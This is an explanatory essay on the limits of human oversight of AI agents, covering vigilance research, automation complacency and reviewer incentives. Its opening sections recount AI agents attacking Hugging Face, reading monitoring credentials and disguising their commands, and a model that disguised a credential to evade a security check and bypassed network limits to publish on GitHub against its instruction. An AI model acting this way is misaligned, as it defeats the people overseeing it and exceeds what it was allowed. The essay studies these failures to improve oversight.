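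Stopping the rest of the activity also took time. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. OpenAI did not finish shutting down all reported work involving the main model's family until 23 July, and it found and shut down another version on 29 July. The delay had also put OpenAI's oversight tools at risk. Axios reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool.

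A commentary in War on the Rocks cites the incident as evidence that agents can coordinate faster than human institutions can. The attack on 11 July did move that fast, but people had time to act during the preceding six weeks and did not put together what they knew. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company had already used knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring techniques. For an earlier alert to help, staff would also have had to make a different decision from the one that on-call staff made on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

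### Reading the record afterwards

Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, agents sent an average of about ten messages and files a minute. Two people at a time could have kept up with that average rate if they had known where to look and had needed only ten seconds for each item. In practice they would have needed much longer per item, since the messages were full of abbreviations and hard to interpret without context.

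To understand them, an investigator also has to read transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues obtained about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent. Many ran to several million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. If each contained only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

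The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to read. Their reports came to well over a thousand pages, too many for three people to check thoroughly.

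Some of the agents' mistakes went undetected for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their AI assistants had deliberately misled them, although they found no instance of it.

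The record also had gaps and falsifications. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and in about 7% of them an agent had disguised which command it was running. All the disguised commands the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. More successful tampering could have gone undetected, though the investigators thought this unlikely. The number of messages is therefore more certain than the account of why agents joined the attack, which relies more on material that AI selected and summarized.

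Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and estimates that this took hours instead of days. Such speed is valuable while an attack is still in progress, even if the first account contains errors. It matters less when an investigator has to determine responsibility months later and has time to read the important passages in full.

### Harm that no single step reveals

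Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents against it, most of which failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the actions together still opened a path into the company's systems. Someone reviewing them one at a time could have dismissed each failure as unimportant.

A person who approves an agent's steps one at a time can miss a harm that arises only from their combination. For example, an agent might copy customers' addresses into a report, save the report in a project folder and, an hour later, give an outside contractor access to that folder. All three actions are routine in many offices. The last approval prompt shows a request to share a folder but not the addresses inside it, so even a careful reviewer could approve it. Dividing the prompts among several reviewers would make a miss more likely, because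 no one would see all three actions.

A person has less time to intervene when danger becomes recognisable late in an agent's task. If an agent takes six actions a minute and the danger becomes recognisable only at the forty-fifth of 50 steps, the person watching has 50 seconds left to intervene, even though the agent has been working for more than seven minutes.

OpenAI encountered this problem with a model it had trained to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. In one, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security check blocked its request because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the check would not recognise it. A reviewer could not have found the model's intention by inspecting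 each command separately, since each could look acceptable by itself, but could have found it in the model's comments to the user and its reasoning, where the model openly stated that it wanted to get around the check.

In another case, OpenAI told the model to post an experiment's results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access, then published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met these restrictions. Someone following the model's attempts would have had up to an hour to intervene, whereas an approval prompt for the final upload would have given them one chance to check it against the original instruction.

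OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

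Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop if the command had not timed out. In another, the model tried to get into colleagues' computing environments without good reason. These examples suggest that the "low severity" rating depended partly on the outcome of the action.

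OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. But it gives no detection rate, and replays do not always reproduce the same behaviour, so the test is only modest evidence. Monitoring also protects only the work it covers. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents had been running in research evaluations, but the company had historically focused its monitoring of reasoning more on internal coding.

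### When late review still helps

OpenAI quickly closed the model's post on GitHub, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it. The post did no harm, but others would likewise have read a leaked password or a customer's medical file before it was removed. If an action has irreversible effects within seconds, a person watching the agent can't prevent them. Protection has to come before the action, through an approval prompt, restricted permissions or a technical barrier such as a sandbox, which confines the agent to an isolated environment. A rate limit can help with harms that build up over many actions, because it gives a person more time to intervene.

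Late review is far more useful when harm accumulates slowly or people can repair it. Knight Capital would have saved about $10 million for each minute sooner it stopped the trading. Lemkin could restore his database after the deletion, so he didn't need to catch the command in time. Hugging Face could replace stolen login details and rebuild its servers, but it could not ensure that nobody kept copies of the four private code collections that agents had downloaded. A single incident can therefore include some actions that people need to prevent and others whose effects they can repair later.

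Someone has to decide in advance which actions belong in which group, and test that the repair methods work. Actions can also become harder to reverse over time. A shop can easily correct a wrong price after an hour, but after a month it may have to refund hundreds of customers. Backups are often kept only for a fixed period. If a team audits an agent's work every seven days and keeps backups for 30, it has at least 23 days after each audit to identify a fault and restore the data. If it keeps them for only five days, the last good copy may be gone before the next audit.

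## Vigilance: why detection falls during long monitoring

Someone who watches an agent can stop it in time only if they notice the first sign of trouble. Psychologists began to study this kind of watching during the Second World War, after British radar operators on patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed enemy submarines more often the longer they watched. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out that the operators had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. Carelessness was therefore an unlikely explanation, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

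### Mackworth's clock

*Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review about sentries at nuclear sites, describes the simplified version of the operators' task that Mackworth built. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face. It moved 0.3 inches every second but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half-hour, which is about 48 in 7,200 movements, or 0.7%.

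In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that participants caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Over the whole watch, participants missed about 12 of the 48 double jumps. If they had kept up their detection rate from the first half-hour, they would still have missed seven or eight, so the decline accounts for only about a third of the misses.

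In later experiments, the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of monitoring jobs, including air traffic control and healthcare, in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) warns that the smooth curve averaged across a group rarely fits an individual, so a manager can't use it to predict when a particular person will begin to miss things.

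Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline, and Shalev summarises the results in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Others received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder. Their detection rose sharply, although waiting for the call had made their performance worse overall. A third group was told that more signals would appear while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this warning had no effect.

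The telephone result is ambiguous because the call both encouraged the participants and interrupted a dull task. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, counts the call as an interruption and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Two ways to miss more

A watcher's hit rate can fall because they have become worse at telling dangerous items from harmless ones, or because they have become more reluctant to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It assumes that the watcher judges how suspicious each item seems and flags everything above a cut-off. Dangerous items seem more suspicious on average, but some harmless ones seem more suspicious than some dangerous ones.

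Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average dangerous item and the average harmless one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for a share of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −2 for 2.3%. A watcher with a d′ of 0 flags the same share of dangerous items as of harmless ones.

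The response criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A higher value means that the watcher needs stronger evidence before flagging anything.

Take the imaginary reviewer who caught 8 of 10 dangerous actions and refused 22 of 990 harmless ones. The hit rate could fall from 80% to 60% in several ways:

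| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 2.2% | 2.85 | 0.58 |
| Lower sensitivity | 60% | 7.8% | 1.68 | 0.58 |
| Stricter criterion | 60% | 0.5% | 2.85 | 1.17 |
| Not looking a quarter of the time | 60% | 1.7% | 2.38 | 0.94 |

The reviewer misses four dangerous actions in both cases, but refuses 77 harmless ones with lower sensitivity and only five with a stricter criterion. A manager could correct the stricter criterion by asking the reviewer to flag more actions, though this would also cause more false alarms. The same request would not help a reviewer who can no longer tell dangerous actions from harmless ones.

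The last row describes a reviewer who performs as well as before when paying attention but is thinking about something else a quarter of the time. Hits and false alarms both drop by a quarter, so the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed while the reviewer is paying attention.

### Which one changes

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of this decline since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, and Jane Mackworth and Taylor to a loss of sensitivity. As Klein and Feltmate recount, Swets reviewed about 30 further studies in the 1970s and found that the criterion consistently became stricter, while sensitivity fell in only some studies, by around 20%. Parasuraman then argued that sensitivity fell only when items arrived at least once every 2.5 seconds and people had to compare each one with a standard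 held in memory.

See and colleagues challenged this view in a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. They compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of each watch and found that it fell in the vast majority of conditions. The average fall, divided by the random variation in the scores, was 0.71. In 45 conditions of the kind that Parasuraman had identified, with simple sensory signals, the fall averaged 0.72. But it averaged 0.91 in seven conditions with slow items and no standard to remember, where his rule predicted no fall. See and colleagues concluded that the loss of sensitivity was much more common than researchers had believed.

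That conclusion depends on measuring d′ accurately, which Skinner and Giesbrecht consider impossible in many vigilance tasks (*Beyond detection rate*, 2025). Calculating d′ requires a false alarm rate, but participants in these tasks make hardly any false alarms. If they make none at the start, they can't make fewer later, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

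The arithmetic makes this worse because z is infinite for a false-alarm rate of zero, so researchers have to replace the zero with a small number. If they use the same number for the beginning and end of a watch, a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 60% always lowers the calculated d′ by 0.59, even when the true sensitivity hasn't changed.

Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest adapting a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond to the few that stay on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Detection in this task declines within about three minutes, so a researcher can repeat the decline several times in one session. In the adapted version, which is still a proposal, different instructions or rewards could encourage participants to flag more images and so produce enough false alarms to measure.

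Thomson and colleagues had already tried another solution. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a list of words, and gave one group occasional decoys, the names of animals without four legs. The decoys produced enough false alarms for a proper measurement. When they compared only the responses to targets and decoys, the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Critics objected to their methods and reasoning. Klein and Feltmate also think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older research and went too far in dismissing the loss of sensitivity in all kinds of monitoring.

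A newer method varies how obvious the signals are. People whose sensitivity has fallen will miss faint signals but still catch obvious ones, while people whose attention has lapsed will miss both. The first study to use this method on the vigilance decrement found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Other researchers applied it to a larger set of data and still found more lapses, but no evidence of lower sensitivity. In an experiment cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, McCarley and colleagues (2026) likewise reported changes in the criterion and in the rates of lapses and guesses, but not in sensitivity.

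The latest evidence therefore suggests that detection falls because people adopt a stricter criterion and have lapses of attention, although nobody has repeated the full range of tasks in the 1995 meta-analysis with the newer method. Lapses are particularly worrying in safety work because a reviewer whose attention lapses could miss even a command to delete a live database, which a reviewer with poor sensitivity would still notice.

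### Why attention fails

The oldest main explanation still in use is that monitoring uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. Watching for a rare event is tiring, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks and lack of sleep made detection fall faster. Critics say the "resource" is vague. Some researchers have tried to identify it with the brain's supply of glucose, but the evidence is weak.

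Another explanation is boredom. A monotonous task takes so little thought that people begin to do it mechanically, and their minds wander. People do report more stray thoughts as a task goes on, and some studies find that they perform better when the task is more varied or demanding. These results are hard to reconcile with simple depletion, since a more demanding task should exhaust people sooner.

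Resource-control theory tries to explain both sets of findings. It holds that people have as much mental capacity at the end of a watch as at the beginning, but gradually lose control over how they use it. Since the mind wanders by default, capacity drifts from the task to other thoughts. The closely related opportunity-cost theory treats this drift as an unconscious choice. The longer nothing happens, the less worthwhile the task seems compared with thinking about something else.

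*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) tested a prediction on which these accounts differ. If memory draws on its own resource, performance should decline more steeply on a task that requires memory. Students played air traffic controllers for 40 minutes, judging a pair of coloured letters every two seconds. One group could compare the two letters on the screen, while the other had to remember which combination meant a collision. Accuracy declined more steeply in the memory group only when the analysis counted slow answers as wrong. Eye tracking showed that both groups took increasingly long to look from one letter to the next and to respond after looking. This pattern suggests that brief failures of control slowed both groups, and that performance fell more on the memory task because it left less spare time.

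The effect of motivation is further evidence against explaining the decline by depletion alone. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe two recent studies in which performance declined less when people were more motivated and interested. If people had run out of capacity, interest could not have restored it. But rewards during a watch have improved performance only briefly, and Sharpe and colleagues point out that even experienced meditators, who deliberately train their attention, eventually decline. The researchers suspect a biological limit but concede that the evidence doesn't establish one.

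Control theory has gaps too. One study found no decline in people's general ability to control their attention during a task, and another found that such a decline was only weakly linked to the loss of vigilance. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people detect targets while steering in a driving simulator. They needed elements of the overload, boredom and opportunity-cost theories to explain the results. Lupiáñez and colleagues expect progress to come from combining the explanations rather than choosing one.

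The disagreement matters most to someone designing a monitoring job when the watcher cannot take breaks, because a depleted watcher needs rest, while a bored one may do better with more to do. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, though other researchers have not always replicated this result.

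### When dangerous items are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed participants a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Participants who saw more targets caught a larger share of them but made more false alarms, which indicates that they needed less evidence to report a target.

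Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a similar effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Their participants looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Participants could take as long as they liked over each image, but they gave up sooner when tools were rare.

Part of the effect may come from hasty key presses rather than failures to see the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let participants correct their last answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. Participants had become so used to answering "no" that they pressed the key before they finished deciding. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder images that resembled X-rayed luggage, even when they could correct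 their answers.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

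Signal detection theory can explain why a competent reviewer would do this. The criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is:

c = ln[(harmless items ÷ dangerous items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

Suppose that a reviewer has a d′ of 2.85 and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If half of the items are dangerous, the best criterion is 0 and the reviewer catches 92% of them. If 1% are dangerous, the best criterion rises to 1.61 and the reviewer catches only 43%, even without being tired or distracted. This reluctance to raise an alarm is sensible if a missed danger is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion is 0 again. The reviewer then catches 92% of the dangerous items but also flags about 76 of the 990 harmless ones in every 1,000, so most of the alarms are false.

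### What helps, and by how much

Breaks and rotation have the clearest support. If two people took turns at Mackworth's clock in half-hour shifts and recovered fully during each rest, they would miss about 16% of the 48 double jumps instead of 24%. This takes two people instead of one unless each can do other work between shifts. Short breaks may be enough. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection, though the interruptions took up about a tenth of the watching time. Sharpe and colleagues note that there are still no agreed limits on how long anyone should monitor without a break.

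Control over the pace of the work can help too, and caffeine reduces the decline without eliminating it. Pairs of watchers detect more signals than one person alone, according to See. If two people each missed 24% of signals independently, both would miss the same signal about 6% of the time. In practice, they are likely to lapse at similar times or miss the same faint signals, and each may rely on the other to watch.

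Feedback reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but giving feedback requires knowing the right answer. In real monitoring, nobody knows about a miss until the damage appears, if then. Airports address this by testing screeners during their normal work. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real bag, then shows whether the screener caught it. This method, known as threat image projection, provides feedback, makes targets less rare and measures the hit rate.

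The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much inserted targets could help. If a supervisor adds 40 dangerous-looking tests to 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous, the share of targets rises from 1% to 4.8%. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.85 who minimises errors would then catch about 65% of the dangerous actions instead of 43%, but would flag about seven harmless actions instead of one. These figures are theoretical and assume that the reviewer cannot tell the tests from real dangers. A reviewer who could tell them apart would catch every test and treat the real actions as before.

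Experiments suggest that practice with frequent targets has lasting effects. According to the National Academies, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals became rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of retraining, with many targets and full feedback, helped people keep a suitable criterion when targets were rare between bursts. Telling people to be careful and other direct attempts to change their criterion had mostly failed.

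### Watching an agent and answering its prompts

Following an agent's output for an hour is much like watching Mackworth's clock. Items arrive at a pace the watcher doesn't control, nearly all are harmless, and the watcher has nothing to do until something goes wrong. Sharpe and colleagues argue similarly that AI tools in radiology and process control turn people who used to search for problems into people who wait for the software to make a mistake.

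People monitoring a system may notice a problem too late to act on it. In an experiment published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a display of 16 targets for two hours, with ten signals in each half-hour. They took significantly longer to detect the signals as the session went on. An AI agent's supervisor who slowed in the same way would have less time to intervene.

But an agent's output, unlike a clock, has meaning, and a developer who needs the work to succeed has a reason to follow it. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of experiments that force people to watch something pointless. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people in surveillance jobs also get worse the longer they monitor, although they cite a mammography study in which readers' sensitivity did not decline.

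Detection can be poor even when it doesn't decline over time. The National Academies describe experiments with complicated displays, some with 36 places where a signal could appear, in which performance hardly fell over several hours but people missed many signals throughout. An agent's log may be more like these displays than like Mackworth's clock. His participants knew exactly what a double jump looked like, while a developer has to recognise a dangerous action that nobody has described beforehand.

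Approval prompts are further from the laboratory task. The agent waits, so the person can take a break between prompts or spend five minutes on one. Each prompt also demands an answer, as in a different laboratory test, the Sustained Attention to Response Task, where people press a key for nearly every digit they see and hold back when a particular one appears. Skinner and Giesbrecht exclude such tests from the study of vigilance because they also measure how well people can suppress a habitual response. Someone who has clicked "yes" 50 times may click it again before they finish reading, like the participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment who answered "no" too quickly.

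A low hit rate on approval prompts can therefore have causes other than long monitoring. Dangerous actions may be so rare that the reviewer has adopted a strict criterion, or the agent may have been reliable for so long that the reviewer has stopped checking. The prompt may also show too little for anyone to tell a dangerous command from a harmless one, so d′ is 0 and resting the reviewer won't raise it.

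A team could distinguish these causes by inserting test prompts at different points in a session and blocking their commands from running. If reviewers catch most of the tests in the first ten minutes and far fewer after forty, shorter sessions should help. If they miss just as many at the start, the team could explain in the prompt what the command will do and see whether reviewers catch more. If they don't, the team could make the tests more frequent for a while, which should help if rarity is the cause.

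## Reliability: why people check dependable systems less

A developer whose agent has worked well for months has little reason to read the next approval prompt closely. Researchers use the term automation complacency for checking a system less because it has usually worked. Bainbridge (1983) foresaw the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Her central irony is that the more advanced an automated system becomes, the more may depend on the people who still look after it.

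### The work that automation leaves

Engineers often automate a process because they consider its operators slow and error-prone. They automate every task they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge argued that the remaining work is watching the system and taking over when it fails.

An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than on an ordinary day, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the process by hand. An operator who is out of practice overshoots when moving the process to a new level, has to correct, and may then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations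 would never learn it.

Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log wouldn't solve this, since people can copy down figures without taking them in. She also questioned whether operators could judge the decisions they were monitoring. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't verify each decision as it happens. It is also unclear why operators should be able to tell when to overrule the computer if their judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision themselves.

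Operators get less practice in dealing with faults when a system is reliable, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if they can't. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

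Some of this applies less to software, because a developer can often pause an agent and take time to read its code, whereas nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. The loss of practice applies more directly, because a developer who delegates the coding writes less code.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Bainbridge offered arguments and observations but did not measure complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested for it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, using a simple computer flight simulation. Twenty-four adults kept a moving target centred with a joystick and transferred fuel between tanks while the computer monitored four gauges. A gauge drifted off centre sixteen times every ten minutes. The computer usually detected and corrected the fault. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press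 a key.

For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of these participants and nine of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, the computer alternated between these two rates. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions.

The groups performed about equally well in the first block, but those with constant reliability caught significantly fewer of the faults the computer missed in every later block. The variable group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the computer stopped detecting faults altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

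Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in total and found the same large gap after about 20 minutes. They also tested people who only had to monitor, with no steering or fuel to manage. These participants detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The faults were evidently visible, but people with other work looked at the gauges too little.

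Detection depended on whether the computer's reliability changed. Within the constant group, people whose computer missed seven faults per block did no better than those whose computer missed two, so these results don't show that people check a system less the more reliable it is. The instructions may also have lowered detection, because the experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, although they also told them to supervise the computer.

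A computer that misses an eighth of all faults is not very dependable, so *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the participants who also had other tasks noticed the failure. Fewer noticed it when it occurred in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, as the vigilance decrement would predict.

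Airline pilots have far more training than these participants and a formal duty to monitor. Airlines introduced that duty after a 1972 crash in which an Eastern Air Lines crew, preoccupied with a burnt-out indicator bulb, did not notice their aircraft descending into the Everglades. Since then, one pilot has flown while the other watches and calls out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

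Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, had sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots monitor flights in a full-motion simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours and missed 35 of 142 altitude callouts, or 25%. They made 82% of the callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, but only 42% of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment.

The flights lasted 16.5 minutes on average, and the pilots' performance did not decline over that time, but their attention wandered from the beginning. About every two minutes, the experimenter asked what they were thinking about, and 36% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight. Their minds wandered about equally often whether the other pilot was using the most advanced automation or flying by hand. Their role made more difference. With the automation on, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41% of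 the time as the monitoring pilot and 21% as the flying pilot, even though both were mainly watching the same system.

In both sets of experiments, people monitored less well when they had other work, though Casner and Schooler did not assign the interruptions at random. The results differ on how well people monitor when they have no other work. The laboratory participants had gauges to watch and little else to think about, while the pilots still missed 18% of their callouts when they had no other task. A developer who reviews an agent between meetings, or while three other agents are running, is closer to the people in both studies who had other work.

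### Doctors who receive a wrong suggestion

An agent often gives its supervisor both an action to check and a conclusion, such as a statement that it has fixed a bug. Automation bias can then lead the supervisor to accept the conclusion despite evidence against it. Medical researchers can measure this effect by giving doctors suggestions that the researchers know are wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assigned breast X-rays to standard categories of cancer risk with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in about 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the most experienced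 in 45%.

That experiment predates today's AI assistants, but a newer trial tested ChatGPT with doctors who had learned about the weaknesses of language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, into two groups. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. One group received advice without errors and scored about 85%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored about 73%. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the drop on them was more than 20 percentage points.

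Both experiments contained far more errors than a dependable system would make, which should have made the doctors more suspicious. But the doctors were working on test cases and could not harm a patient, so they may have been less careful than usual. The second trial suggests that warning people about AI errors does not fully protect them, but it had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped.

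### Paying people to check

A company might try to counter complacency by paying people to check carefully. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises work by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. When errors are rare, nearly all the effort of checking goes into work that was already correct, so reviewers are tempted to skip it.

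A simple bonus scheme with invented numbers shows how this can happen. It rests on these assumptions:

- Checking an item costs the reviewer effort worth $1 and catches 80% of errors.
- The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, but later learns whether an error got through.
- The reviewer cares only about pay and effort, and the employer can pay a bonus but can't impose a fine.
- Each error that gets through costs the employer $10,000.

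The employer pays a bonus for every item that turns out to contain no error. Let *p* be the share of items that the AI gets wrong. A reviewer who never checks earns the bonus with probability 1 − *p*, and one who checks earns it with probability 1 − 0.2*p*. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by only 0.8*p*, so it pays the reviewer to check if:

bonus × 0.8*p* ≥ $1

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per item | Loss avoided per check |
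|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $800 |
| 1% | $125 | $80 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $8 |

At an error rate of 1%, a dollar's worth of effort spent checking an item would save the employer $80 on average. But to get reviewers to make that effort, the employer would have to pay a $125 bonus on almost every item, so the employer is better off without the check. The scheme is expensive because a reviewer who never checks would still earn the bonus 99% of the time.

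The employer could instead pay only for errors found. Each payment would have to match the bonus in the table, but payments would be rare enough to keep the average cost at $1 per item. The cost per error found still rises from $12.50 to $1,250. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would check an average of 1,250 items between payments, and few people would accept such an uncertain income. Reviewers would also be tempted to report trivial faults as errors. An employer who can verify the checking itself, for example with inserted test targets, has less need for either scheme.

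According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational company may respond by adopting better AI later, doing without oversight and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The cockpit experiments lend little support to the last option, since people monitored a constantly poor system no better than a constantly good one. Bainbridge also warned against deliberately raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it.

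A more promising approach is to use AI with predictable weaknesses. If a system with a 1% error rate made all its errors in a recognisable tenth of its tasks, the error rate in that tenth would be 10%. The reviewer could ignore the rest, and the bonuses would average $1.25 per item across all tasks instead of $125. However, the risky tenth is hard to recognise because AI tools tend to fail unpredictably as well as rarely.

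The argument is theoretical. The Initiative suggests that it helps explain why many AI projects stall after early success, but offers no data. Many reviewers also care about their work, their reputation or the people an error would hurt, which would reduce the pay they need. The summary counters that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, and the pilots' missed callouts are consistent with that.

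### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

Paying people to oversee AI can increase their effort but not their competence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who use AI for long periods lose the abilities they need to oversee it, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

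Mitchell and colleagues cite good evidence that people take shortcuts. In one study, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence that skills decline over time is weaker. It consists of reports from developers who find supervision stultifying, and early findings of reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Boredom is not a loss of skill, and brain connectivity while writing an essay is weak evidence of whether the writer could later find a fault in an agent's work.

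Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured skill more directly in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Finding these growths takes a skill close to the one oversight needs, because doctors must notice something abnormal without help. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

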